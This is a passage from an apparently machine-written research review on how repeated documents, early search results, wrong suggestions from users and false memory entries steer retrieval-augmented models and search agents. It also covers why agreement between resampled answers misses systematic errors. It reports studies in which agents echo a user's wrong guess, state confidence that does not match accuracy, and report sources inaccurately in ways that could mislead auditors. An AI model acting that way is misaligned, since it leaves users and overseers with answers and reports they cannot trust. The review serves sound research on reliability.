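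The flip rate also makes the value of 0.0074 implausible. Llama-3.1-70B changed 12.1% of its answers when it received the full sets. At that value, those flips would have involved an average change of only 0.06, even if no other probability had moved. The curve is probably more accurate, but it explains less than half of the variation among the ten models, so the evidence for an effect of size is weak.

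### When every document supports the right answer

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) removed both the models' prior knowledge and disagreement between documents. It used an existing dataset about 100 invented events, each described in 15 documents from five genres: news, social media, corporate text, encyclopaedia articles and blogs. The main test had 1,900 questions with short answers. Without documents, none of the four models answered more than 4% of the questions correctly.

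Each model then received up to five documents, which were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it by another language model, or documents from different genres. An earlier check with GPT-4o had confirmed that each original document was enough to answer the question. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
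| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases rarely made a significant difference compared with one document. The exceptions were small, at most 3.7 percentage points, and went in both directions. Documents from different genres improved every model's results at every number of documents tested. Five documents from different genres beat five copies by 12 to 25 percentage points, which Ross and colleagues also report as a relative gain of 17% to 47%.

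A wider variety of documents may help because it is more likely to include the exact words of the answer. To test this, Ross and colleagues selected 252 questions whose documents never gave the answer verbatim or nearly verbatim. Llama-3.1-8B still improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, and neither copies nor paraphrases helped significantly.

They conclude that the benefit comes from variety of genre, but some genres were much easier for the models than others. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was 80.4% with a single encyclopaedia article and 53.2% with a single social media post. A set with all five genres always includes an encyclopaedia article. Gemma-3-12B answered 82.4% of questions correctly from an encyclopaedia article alone, slightly more than from all five genres together. These two results come from different sets of questions, but they suggest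 that one clearly written document may account for much of the gain. Testing sets of five different news articles would help separate the effect of genre from the effect of having more documents, and the dataset has about that many for each event.

The documents in this experiment varied in wording and genre, but every fact about the invented event came from the people who invented it. All the documents also supported the right answer. The gain therefore shows that varied documents make an answer easier to extract, not that they help a model reject a wrong one. If all five had given the same wrong date, the models would presumably have extracted it more easily too.

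Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, found a similar result when they copied passages for questions about real facts. They gave the model Qwen-3 8B five passages for each of 200 questions, then added a second copy of one passage, preferably one that supported the right answer and that the model had used. Accuracy was 58.5% with and without the copy. GPT-5.2's accuracy went from 69% to 67% on 100 questions, which was not a significant change. Deleting the passage instead of copying it reduced Qwen-3 8B's accuracy to 28.5%.

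The copy did slightly change which passages the models reported using. That could mislead an auditor who relies on such reports, even when the answer stays the same.

### Repetition as a tiebreaker

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models choose between conflicting documents when they have no knowledge of their own to decide the answer. Thirteen open models chose between two equally plausible values, such as two birth dates for an invented person. Each value appeared in a short table with an invented source. When each value appeared once, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

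Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways. They measured how far each change shifted the models' preference, on average:

- Two identical tables, each from a different account: 33.9 points.
- One table that named both accounts as its source: 6.2 points.
- Two identical tables from the same account: 30.0 points.

A second source had little effect unless the text also appeared twice. Repeating the text had nearly the full effect even without a second source, and it made all thirteen models favour the social media value. This is a very simple form of correlation neglect, because a table repeated by the same source provides no more evidence than a single table.

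Instructing models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original preference for government sources. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources disagreed.

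The trained model's responses to two tables from different accounts were also closer to its responses to one table naming both. This is an improvement if the accounts copied each other, but it could discard useful evidence if they did not. Even when several reports come from one source, they can be worth more than a single report. Three people who read the same council record share any mistake in it, but they may misread it separately, so a second reading still has some value. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes a test that allows for this. The test uses two sources with three reports each, sets the reports' reliability and dependence in advance, and compares a model's answer with the exact result of Bayes' rule. This kind of test can detect both too much and too little discounting.

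In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, neither value was true and the models had to choose one without writing out their reasoning, so the results measure preference rather than accuracy. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested accuracy by having language models judge whether news stories were true. One judge accepted 67% of false stories backed by reworded copies. Two of the judges also responded to the number of different outlets, although they could not reliably tell whether the outlets' reports were independent. Repetition also increased acceptance of true stories. When the researchers removed copies of real articles, the judge Llama 3.2 accepted fewer false stories but also 10 percentage points fewer true ones.

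### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement disappears once one asks whether the documents had another answer to displace.

| Experiment | Competing answer | Prior knowledge | What the researchers measured | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphade | The model's own earlier answer | Yes | Flipped answers | Larger than that of distinct documents |
| Schuster and colleagues | A value in another document | No | Preference for a value | Large |
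| Ross and colleagues | None | Almost none | Correct answers | Very small |
| Jain and Vedam | None added | Some | Correct answers | No significant effect |

If all the documents support the same answer and the model's own knowledge doesn't suggest another, an extra copy of a document has no competing answer to outweigh. It also doesn't help a model that failed to extract the answer from the first copy. But if there are two competing answers, the extra copy can change which one the model gives. In the bridge example, a second copy of the press release might have no visible effect while the press release is the only source, but could decide the answer once the engineer's page is also in the model's input.

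Ross and colleagues describe their result as somewhat contrary to earlier findings on paraphrases. But their test could not have reproduced Naphade's flips, because their models had almost no earlier answers to change. The measures also differ. A flip is an error only if the original answer was right, and GroupQA has no answer key. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which measures how models respond to conflicting evidence, likewise cautions against treating sensitivity to such cues as a measure of correctness.

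The remaining difference is that distinct documents beat paraphrases in Ross and colleagues' experiment, while paraphrases eventually beat distinct documents in Naphade's. Document quality may partly explain this. GPT-4o could answer the question from each of Ross and colleagues' original documents, whereas the labelling models rated three quarters of GroupQA's documents as weak evidence. One sample paragraph, meant to be an argument about the diamond industry, is an entry from a reference list. Adding paragraphs like that to a good argument may persuade a model less than repeating the argument.

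*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a wrong answer from an outside source more often when they already considered that answer likely. Tests that insert an arbitrary wrong value can therefore understate the risk from plausible errors. For example, a false opening date of 1931 for a footbridge is probably more dangerous than 1531, because a footbridge could easily have opened in 1931. The same paper reports signs that models are sensitive to some kinds of dependence between sources, so their correlation neglect may be only partial.

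### Varied documents that strengthen an error

Variety made true answers easier to extract in Ross and colleagues' experiment, and in training it can have a similar effect on false ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how thoroughly a model takes up a false fact from its training documents. For one fact, they described in detail a world in which bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. A language model expanded the description into 40,000 documents, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks. Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

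The researchers asked the model about the fact directly and also checked whether it applied the fact in other tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, explaining safety rules in a commercial kitchen or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the true fact or the false one.

To isolate the effect of variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. More variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions but greatly increased the influence of the false fact on the indirect tasks.

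Each set of 40,000 documents came from a single source, the invented description. The documents varied widely in type and wording but contained no independent evidence. Varied documents can therefore strengthen an error even without independent support, and direct questions about the fact may not reveal how far the error has spread.

Variety mattered most for claims that were hard to believe. Slocum and colleagues also tested reusing a smaller set of documents several times while keeping the amount of training constant. For plausible false facts, this worked about as well as the larger set. For one implausible fact, reducing the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the share of answers consistent with the false fact from 80% to 50%.

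The apparent credibility of the documents had little influence, with almost no difference between claims attributed to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular. Documents were more effective when they stated the false fact clearly and agreed with the rest of the description. Copies of one report can easily meet both conditions because they tend to agree.

Training differs from retrieval, so these results do not transfer directly to documents in a model's input. When Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the model's instructions instead of its training data, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The model usually held on to false facts from training throughout a four-turn debate with another model, unless they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The finding about variety applies most directly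 to systems that train retrieved information into a lasting memory, as in *From Lookups to Lessons*, and to new models trained on web pages that repeat one another's mistakes.

### Effects on stated confidence

Documents can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Jain and Vedam asked models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and defined the confidence error as the distance between that number and 1 for a right answer, or 0 for a wrong one. Adding a copy of a passage barely changed the average error of Qwen-3 8B, which went from 0.422 to 0.424. The average error of GPT-5.2 rose from 0.309 to 0.338, but the increase was not significant.

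This does not show that the copy left confidence unchanged. If the model became more confident in every answer, the error would fall on right answers and rise on wrong ones. With 58.5% of answers right, raising confidence by 0.1 on every answer would change the average error by only about 0.017, within the margin of uncertainty Jain and Vedam report. Their measure could easily miss the overconfidence that correlation neglect would produce.

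Their data do show high confidence when the key passage is missing. Deleting it left 28.5% of Qwen-3 8B's answers correct and raised the average confidence error to 0.639. If the model was at least as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, these figures imply that its average stated confidence in wrong answers was between 82% and 89%.

Liu and colleagues also measured whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They used the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. With ordinary retrieval, they found averages between 0.55 and 0.68, depending on the model and search method. A user who accepted only high-confidence answers would still accept many wrong ones.

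In their controlled test, where the right passage was always present, adding two passages that supported a wrong answer reduced this measure by 9% in one model and 16% in the other. Adding two completely irrelevant passages reduced it by nearly as much but raised average confidence. Higher confidence after a model receives more text is therefore not a reliable sign that it has received more evidence.

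Other results are less discouraging. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* found that one supporting passage among ten was enough for very good calibration, and that adding ten more unhelpful passages made no significant difference. Increasing the number of supporting passages from one to five improved calibration on an English question set but worsened it on a Chinese one.

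None of the studies that measured confidence varied the number of copies supporting a wrong answer. Schuster and colleagues came closest, because their preference measure is based on the probability a model assigns to each answer. Repetition shifted that measure by about 30 points. They did not ask the models to state their confidence, so it is unknown whether a model would report higher confidence in "1931" after five copies than after one.

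## Experiments with search agents and agent memory: how early evidence steers later search

The models in the previous section were given documents by the researchers, but a search agent chooses its own. An early document can therefore influence the answer by affecting how the model weighs other evidence or which other evidence it receives. To tell these effects apart, researchers keep the question and the document collection fixed, change only the agent's starting point, and log every search and every page it opens.

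Xiao and Yu did this with 1,000 small artificial document collections, which they call worlds. Each has a question with a known answer and 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, so models cannot answer from what they learned in training. The documents are typically 17 or 18 words long. An agent can run a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with nine-word extracts, or open one document in full. They tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Z.AI and MiniMax.

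The three main tests used 200 worlds each. They changed the order of the first results, the agent's history of earlier searches, or its starting hypothesis. The other 400 worlds varied the number of documents that support the wrong answer.

### The order of the first results

One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Each agent answered it twice, and the first page of results contained the same three documents both times: one naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one naming neither. The document naming the wrong person was at the top for one attempt, and the document naming the right person was at the top for the other.

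Ranking the wrong document first increased the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong name in about 69% of runs when the wrong document came first and in about 3% when the right one did. The tenth model, Fable 5, returned an empty response in 74 of 400 runs, so the direction of its effect is uncertain.

The effect almost disappeared when the models received all the relevant documents in full and did not have to search. Nine models showed no detectable effect, but Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong answers rose 7.5 points when a wrong document came first.

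Order therefore seems to matter more when an agent has to search, but the two conditions also differed in how much evidence the model had. Each world contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. A model that received all five could follow the majority. A searching agent had only three tool calls, so after one search it could open only two documents. If it opened one for each answer, it had no majority to follow, and declining to choose was then reasonable. GLM-5, which had the smallest effect of the nine models, declined in 89% of its runs.

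When models had every document, wrong answers were also too rare to show much effect of order. GPT-5.6 Luna gave at most two in 400 such runs. It gave the right answer more often when a document supporting that answer came first (141 of 200 runs, compared with 125), and GLM-5 had a similar gap. These differences could be due to chance, but the test doesn't rule out that order affected how often models committed to the right answer.

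Earlier documents did have more influence in GroupQA, where models also received all the documents at once. But Xiao and Yu treated results within 5 points of each other as equivalent, so the 3.5% effect on Llama-3.1-70B is compatible with their finding.

### Corrections that agents did not open, or opened and did not use

In the table, "correction" means a document that names the right person, and the logs record whether an agent opened one. The last two columns cover only runs in which the wrong document ranked first.

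| Model | Increase in wrong answers (points) | Wrong when the agent opened the correction | Wrong when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 66% of 181 runs | 100% of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
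| Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

Opus 5 opened the correction in 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong name in those runs. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in two thirds of them. Opening more documents might therefore prevent most of Opus 5's errors, but MiniMax M2.5 would need to weigh the documents differently.

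The agents chose what to open, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. The extract also often showed part of the right name before an agent opened anything. An agent that opened one document on each side had a tie, because the correction contained nothing to show that it was more reliable than the other document. MiniMax M2.5's error was therefore to let rank break the tie.

The size of the effect depends on details of the set-up. In two earlier versions, with different rules for tool calls and for building the first page, every model's effect was in the same direction, but the size of Opus 5's effect ranged from 7 to 36 points across the three versions.

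### Dead ends

The second test examined whether failed searches make an agent continue along the same unproductive line of search. In one question, the agent had to identify the organisation that the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer, while a separate chain starts with the organising committee and ends at an unrelated organisation. Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten searches along the second chain into the agent's history, as if it had already made them, and then allowed it 12 tool calls of its own. They counted an agent as switching strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the first chain.

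A long history might distract a model regardless of its content, so control runs used an equally long history of searches that returned only irrelevant documents from the same world. With no history, every model switched in every run. With the irrelevant history, all still did except Qwen3-Next, which switched in 87% of runs. Compared with the irrelevant history, the dead-end history reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points in seven models and by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next, to 23.5%. MiniMax M2.5 always switched. Fable 5 was excluded from this test because its safety filter blocks invented histories.

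Telling a model that another assistant had made the failed searches made no detectable difference. Sunk cost, people's tendency to continue with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, is therefore a poor explanation here. The names in the history may simply have supplied words for the next queries.

In a further exploratory test, the agents produced the history themselves. Their first five searches returned results that favoured the dead end, and later searches returned normal results. Many runs ended before a sixth search. Qwen3-Next reached a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, but switched in 24 of those. Opus 5 almost always reached one and then switched 85% of the time. When agents reached a dead end by themselves, stopping too soon was often a bigger problem than persisting.

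### A wrong suggestion from the user

In the third test, the user suggested a wrong candidate, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Control runs used the same question without a suggestion. Each candidate had three supporting documents, but the documents differed in quality. Records from the time named the right author of a work, and later records named someone else, so an agent that read both kinds had a reason to choose one candidate over the other. The agent could make up to eight tool calls.

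Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy, while six other models lost between 15.2 and 43.5 points. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because of missing answers. In the table, "returned" and "opened" refer to documents that support the right answer, and the rate without a suggestion comes first. The last two columns show the results when Xiao and Yu kept the wrong suggestion but told the agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

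| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Correction returned | Correction opened | Opening, with instruction | Accuracy, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | +7.0 | −10.5 |
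| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | Not tested | Not tested |

The suggestion lowered accuracy at different stages in different models. For the two GPT-5.6 models, it changed what the search returned. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% without the suggestion. The same thing happened in the bridge example, where the agent searched for a 1931 opening ceremony. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved the correction but opened it less than half as often as before. The other three models opened nearly as many corrections as before but still lost accuracy.

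The search tool contributed to the first pattern because it ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and the documents on the two sides use different vocabularies. When a query contains the suggested name, the tool ranks the documents that support that name higher, even if the agent is only trying to verify the claim. A search based on meaning might return a more even mixture.

Correct suggestions improved accuracy, by up to 30.5 points for Luna, so relying on a user's guess is sensible if users are usually right. The experiment can't distinguish that kind of trust from sycophancy or confirmation bias. When agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

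The instruction restored much of the accuracy that Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next had lost, and their rate of opening corrections rose by about as much as their accuracy. In the other two models, the two measures did not rise together. GLM-5 opened hardly any more corrections but gained 30.1 points, more than it had lost to the suggestion. MiniMax M2.5 opened more corrections and became less accurate. A second instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate, reduced its accuracy by 12.5 points. These were exploratory tests of six models, one of which, Sonnet 4.6, had no lost accuracy to recover. Still, they show that an operator cannot judge such an instruction by how many opposing documents the agent opens.

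### Correcting one's own earlier answer

An agent may also start from its own mistake. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tested this with BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 difficult questions, a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human labels showing which documents contain the answers. Four open models first answered the questions without documents. The researchers then put each model's wrong answers back into the conversation and asked those questions again.

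In the first part, the models could not search and received passages the researchers had chosen. When the passages contained the right answer, adding a confident statement of the earlier wrong answer reduced Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2%. The other three models lost 2 points or less. When the wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be certain and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell further, to 40.3%, and gpt-oss lost 12.6 points, more often because it declined to answer than because it agreed with the user. Receiving all the evidence at once therefore protected most of the tested models from an earlier wrong answer, but not all of them.

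The earlier answer had much more influence when the passages were on topic but did not contain the right answer. Without a suggested answer, Gemma declined to answer 383 such questions, which was appropriate because the passages did not settle them. When given a confident statement of its earlier mistake, it repeated the mistake on 160 of them.

In the second part, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched the collection for up to 20 rounds, on 25 and 26 questions. Each search returned five results with a title and a 500-character preview. The researchers compared unaided search with three kinds of intervention:

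- **A page with the answer, ranked first in the first search.** Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and by 10 for Nemotron, though the second figure could be chance. Both agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of these runs.
- **A decisive passage, placed directly in the input.** Accuracy rose by 57.1 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.
- **An irrelevant passage, placed in the input in the same way.** This was the control for the second intervention. The decisive passage beat it by 51 and 22.4 points.

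Even with the decisive passage in its input from the start, Nemotron used up all its rounds without returning an answer in 19 of 51 runs. These runs would count as successes if they were scored only on the log of retrieved documents. Nemotron gave a readable answer in 26 runs, and 21 of those answers were right.

Larger runs with 100 questions per agent tested whether longer lists of results help. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents that agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

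In the same runs, the wrong earlier answer raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. It did not measurably change which pages the agents retrieved, whereas the user's suggestion did in Xiao and Yu's tests of GPT-5.6. The two studies used different models and search methods, with the BrowseComp-Plus agents here searching by embeddings instead of shared words.

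### Long searches that miss the key document

Most of the errors in those larger runs did not repeat the earlier answer. With that answer in the conversation, Qwen3.5 failed on 74 of the 100 questions and Nemotron on 81.

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a simpler explanation for why search agents fail: they never find the key document. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same search component. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a document sufficient for the answer and others did not, the agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. For five of the six agents, more than half of all errors came from runs that had retrieved no such document.

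Searching longer rarely helped. After 25 searches, the share of questions for which an agent had found a key document was within 10 percentage points of its final level for every agent. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but most of the extra searches returned nothing new. Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that it is reasonable for an agent without an answer to keep searching, so the longer runs are partly a result of failure.

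These figures show how much finding the document matters, but not why an agent misses it. All the agents used the same search component, yet on average they found between 52% and 78.7% of the key documents, so much of the difference must come from their queries. A wrong early hypothesis is one possible cause of bad queries. In one case, the clues described a state that borders a region of a neighbouring country, and the answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread the border clue, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate state after another and found Idaho.

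Early commitment can also help. On another question, GLM 5.1 identified one person and verified the details in 19 turns, while Kimi K2.6 guessed at different answers for 90 turns without finding that person.

Other long searches show how an agent can get stuck. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* describes one run in which twelve rounds of five results returned only 28 different documents, and the search never reached the two most important parts of the question. In another run, the agent wrote new queries in all seven rounds, but every one concerned the same half of a two-part question about climate data. A check for repeated documents would catch the first problem but could miss the second. The examples come from 175 runs, and the paper doesn't report how common either pattern was.

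*NoteVQA* (2026) attempts to count how often search agents adopt a wrong hypothesis early and use later searches to support it. It consists of 252 questions that people posted with photos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform. Giving Qwen3.5-397B access to search corrected 33 of its errors but introduced 28 new ones. Another instance of the same model classified the 157 failed search runs and assigned 111 to the category for this pattern, including 21 of the 28 new errors.

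The count is weak evidence for the cause, because no run had a different starting hypothesis for comparison and useful evidence turned up in only about 0.1% of web searches and 6% of page visits. An agent that finds nothing useful has no reason to change its first idea, so it will look as if it is clinging to it.

Both explanations can be true of the same run. In Xiao and Yu's third test, the suggestion made Luna miss the correction, and missing it led to the wrong answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues would classify such a run as a retrieval failure. No one knows how many ordinary retrieval failures begin with a wrong hypothesis, because measuring that would require rerunning real searches from different starting points.

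### False beliefs in written memory

A written memory can carry an early mistake into later tasks. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave thirteen AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents had no assigned goal. Every hour, the island and the agent's conversation reset, but the agent kept its files, including one for general knowledge and techniques. An agent could therefore carry what it learned into the next hour only by writing it down.

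The agents started with identical files on identical islands, but their histories diverged. Twelve recorded a technique for jumping while moving. The thirteenth did not, and it never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, although, as in a learning trap, the better option was available throughout. Another agent had wrongly recorded as fact that a rock could not be placed, which ruled out using the rock as a step in its attempts to reach the Spire, a high point on the island. When it eventually tried again at a greater height, the placement succeeded, and it began to use the rock that way.

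Cloos and colleagues then tested the agents on four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, and edited their files to test how the notes affected performance. Deleting the description of a technique impaired performance on the task that required it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. Because only the file changed, the improvement is direct evidence that a recorded error was lowering an agent's performance, though it concerns one error in an artificial world.

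*MemDoctor* (2026) inserted errors into the memory of an agent that answers questions about long dialogues with images. Distorted facts raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 80% of the distorted facts were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The agent cited the altered record in 97% of the wrong answers, which made the error harder to diagnose. When the researchers asked a model to find the fault, it reported nothing wrong in two thirds of the distortion cases. When they also told it that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the fault to the answering step, because the record appeared to support the answer.

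New observations do not necessarily correct an error in an agent's memory. In a run that *KEEPER* (2026) examines, the memory recorded that the agent was in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent was actually in a kitchen, and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot. That claim remained for several more updates, despite repeated observations of an empty pot, before it became vague and disappeared. In the meantime, the recorded location became wrong again.

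A stored error can override a correct calculation. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose past examples had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent worked out the right answer, 61, and then doubled it to 122. In another case, the agent was more confident in the wrong answers that such a link produced than in its correct ones. These examples were selected, so they show that the failure can happen but don't establish how often it does.

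Errors can also multiply if an agent stores the results of its own work. *Belief Memory* (2026) uses the term self-reinforcing error for cases where an agent acts on a stored conclusion and generates observations that seem to confirm it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related loop in agents that retrieve records of past tasks as examples to follow. A bad example leads to a bad result, which the agent may then store as a new example. Bad records are harmful even without that loop. When the researchers added noise to the starting memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though no new records entered the memory.

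Deleting a false belief is therefore a less reliable repair than the island experiment might suggest. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that a faulty rule can shape the records of later tasks, and the agent may then infer the same rule again from those records. Someone who deletes the note "opened 1931" would also have to find every later note that the agent based on it.

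## Analysis of retrieval logs: when repeated answers agree and are wrong

The studies in the previous section used answer keys to identify when an agent had settled on a wrong answer. Operators of deployed systems usually have no answer key, so they must look for other warning signs. They commonly ask the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence.

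Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. They sample several answers and group two together if each implies the other, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as the same answer. The simplest version of semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. For five answers, it is 0 if all have the same meaning, 0.50 if one differs from the other four, and 1.61 if all five differ from each other.

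Researchers usually score such a measure by its AUROC, which is 0.5 if it separates wrong answers from right ones no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the exact wording.

The models in these question-answering tests had no retrieved documents. The method also targets only arbitrary errors, as when a model names one target of a cancer drug in some samples and a different one in others. Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help when outputs are systematically bad. Practical advice can leave out this limit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspectives article, describes answers as more trustworthy when they agree and the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows".

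### Why resampling repeats the evidence

Let q be the question, r an answer and c a set of retrieved passages. The probability of an answer is an average over the sets the system might retrieve:

p(r | q) = Σ p(r | q, c) · p(c | q), summed over c.

Suppose one set, c\*, comes back with probability α. Separating it from the rest gives

p(r | q) = α · p(r | q, c\*) + (1 − α) · p′(r),

where p′(r) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the other sets. The probability of any answer therefore differs from p(r | q, c\*) by at most 1 − α. When α is close to 1, repeated sampling varies the wording of the answer but hardly ever the evidence behind it.

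If a pipeline retrieves once and then samples five answers, α is exactly 1. Some variation in retrieval may not help. Suppose the system in the bridge example runs a new search for each answer. In 98% of searches, it retrieves the five copies of the press release and answers 1931 99% of the time. In the other 2%, it also retrieves the engineer's page and answers 1931 half the time. Overall, it answers 1931 about 98% of the time, so five samples would all give 1931 about 90% of the time, and twenty samples about 67% of the time. Larger samples would estimate the 98% more precisely, but this is not the probability that 1931 is right.

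### Silent errors in six question sets

In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) measured how often repeated answers agree and are wrong. Julka calls a wrong answer a silent error if all the sampled answers have the same meaning and their embeddings show no measurable spread. Retrieval-state lock-in is a silent error in which every sample relied on the same defective retrieval. The search may have returned nothing usable, so the model answered from its parametric knowledge, or it may have returned coherent material about the wrong thing.

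The study compared dense retrieval, the ordinary search by embeddings, with a system that also uses a knowledge graph. A language model builds the graph by extracting people, places and other entities from the documents, and the relations between them. The system finds the entities in a question, follows their links and logs the path. If that fails, it uses dense retrieval. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini to write answers and had similar accuracy.

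One question asked which pharaoh gave his name to the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I. The graph search instead led to Ramesses II, who completed that temple and built his own nearby, and all five sampled answers named him. Dense retrieval produced the same mistake.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that were silent when each question was sampled five times. HotpotQA appears twice because Julka tested it with two document collections.

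| Question set | Dense retrieval | Graph-based system |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical, yes/no) | 84% of 25 | 67% of 27 |
| RealMedQA (clinical) | 9% of 11 | 8% of 12 |
| HotpotQA | 59% of 78 | 46% of 94 |
| HotpotQA FullWiki | 45% of 58 | 18% of 73 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79% of 61 | 55% of 76 |
| MuSiQue | 51% of 47 | 42% of 57 |
| All | 59% of 280 | 42% of 339 |

A method that relies only on disagreement could therefore detect at most 41% of the errors under dense retrieval and 58% in the graph-based system. An error counts as silent here only if all five answers agree. If one dissenting answer were allowed, the share of silent errors would rise to 84% under dense retrieval and 69% in the graph-based system. Larger samples made little difference in the one dense-retrieval test that used them. With twenty answers per question on a smaller part of 2WikiMultiHopQA, 68% of the errors were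 still silent.

Agreement is still informative on average. In the graph-based system, Julka's measure of spread had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, depending on the question set. The measure can detect errors that vary from sample to sample, but not errors that repeat across samples.

### Why these rates are upper bounds on lock-in

A silent error can occur even when retrieval has worked. The model may repeat a mistake it learned in training despite having adequate passages, or the answer key may be wrong or ambiguous. Repeated answers can also agree by chance. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, five samples will all give that answer in 17% of cases.

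Silent errors are common even without retrieval. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made about as many of these errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these repeated errors, which is close to what the definition implies, since errors without disagreement cannot have higher entropy than right answers. The poor results of other methods are more informative. The models' own word probabilities had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63, and asking a model whether its answer was true had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75.

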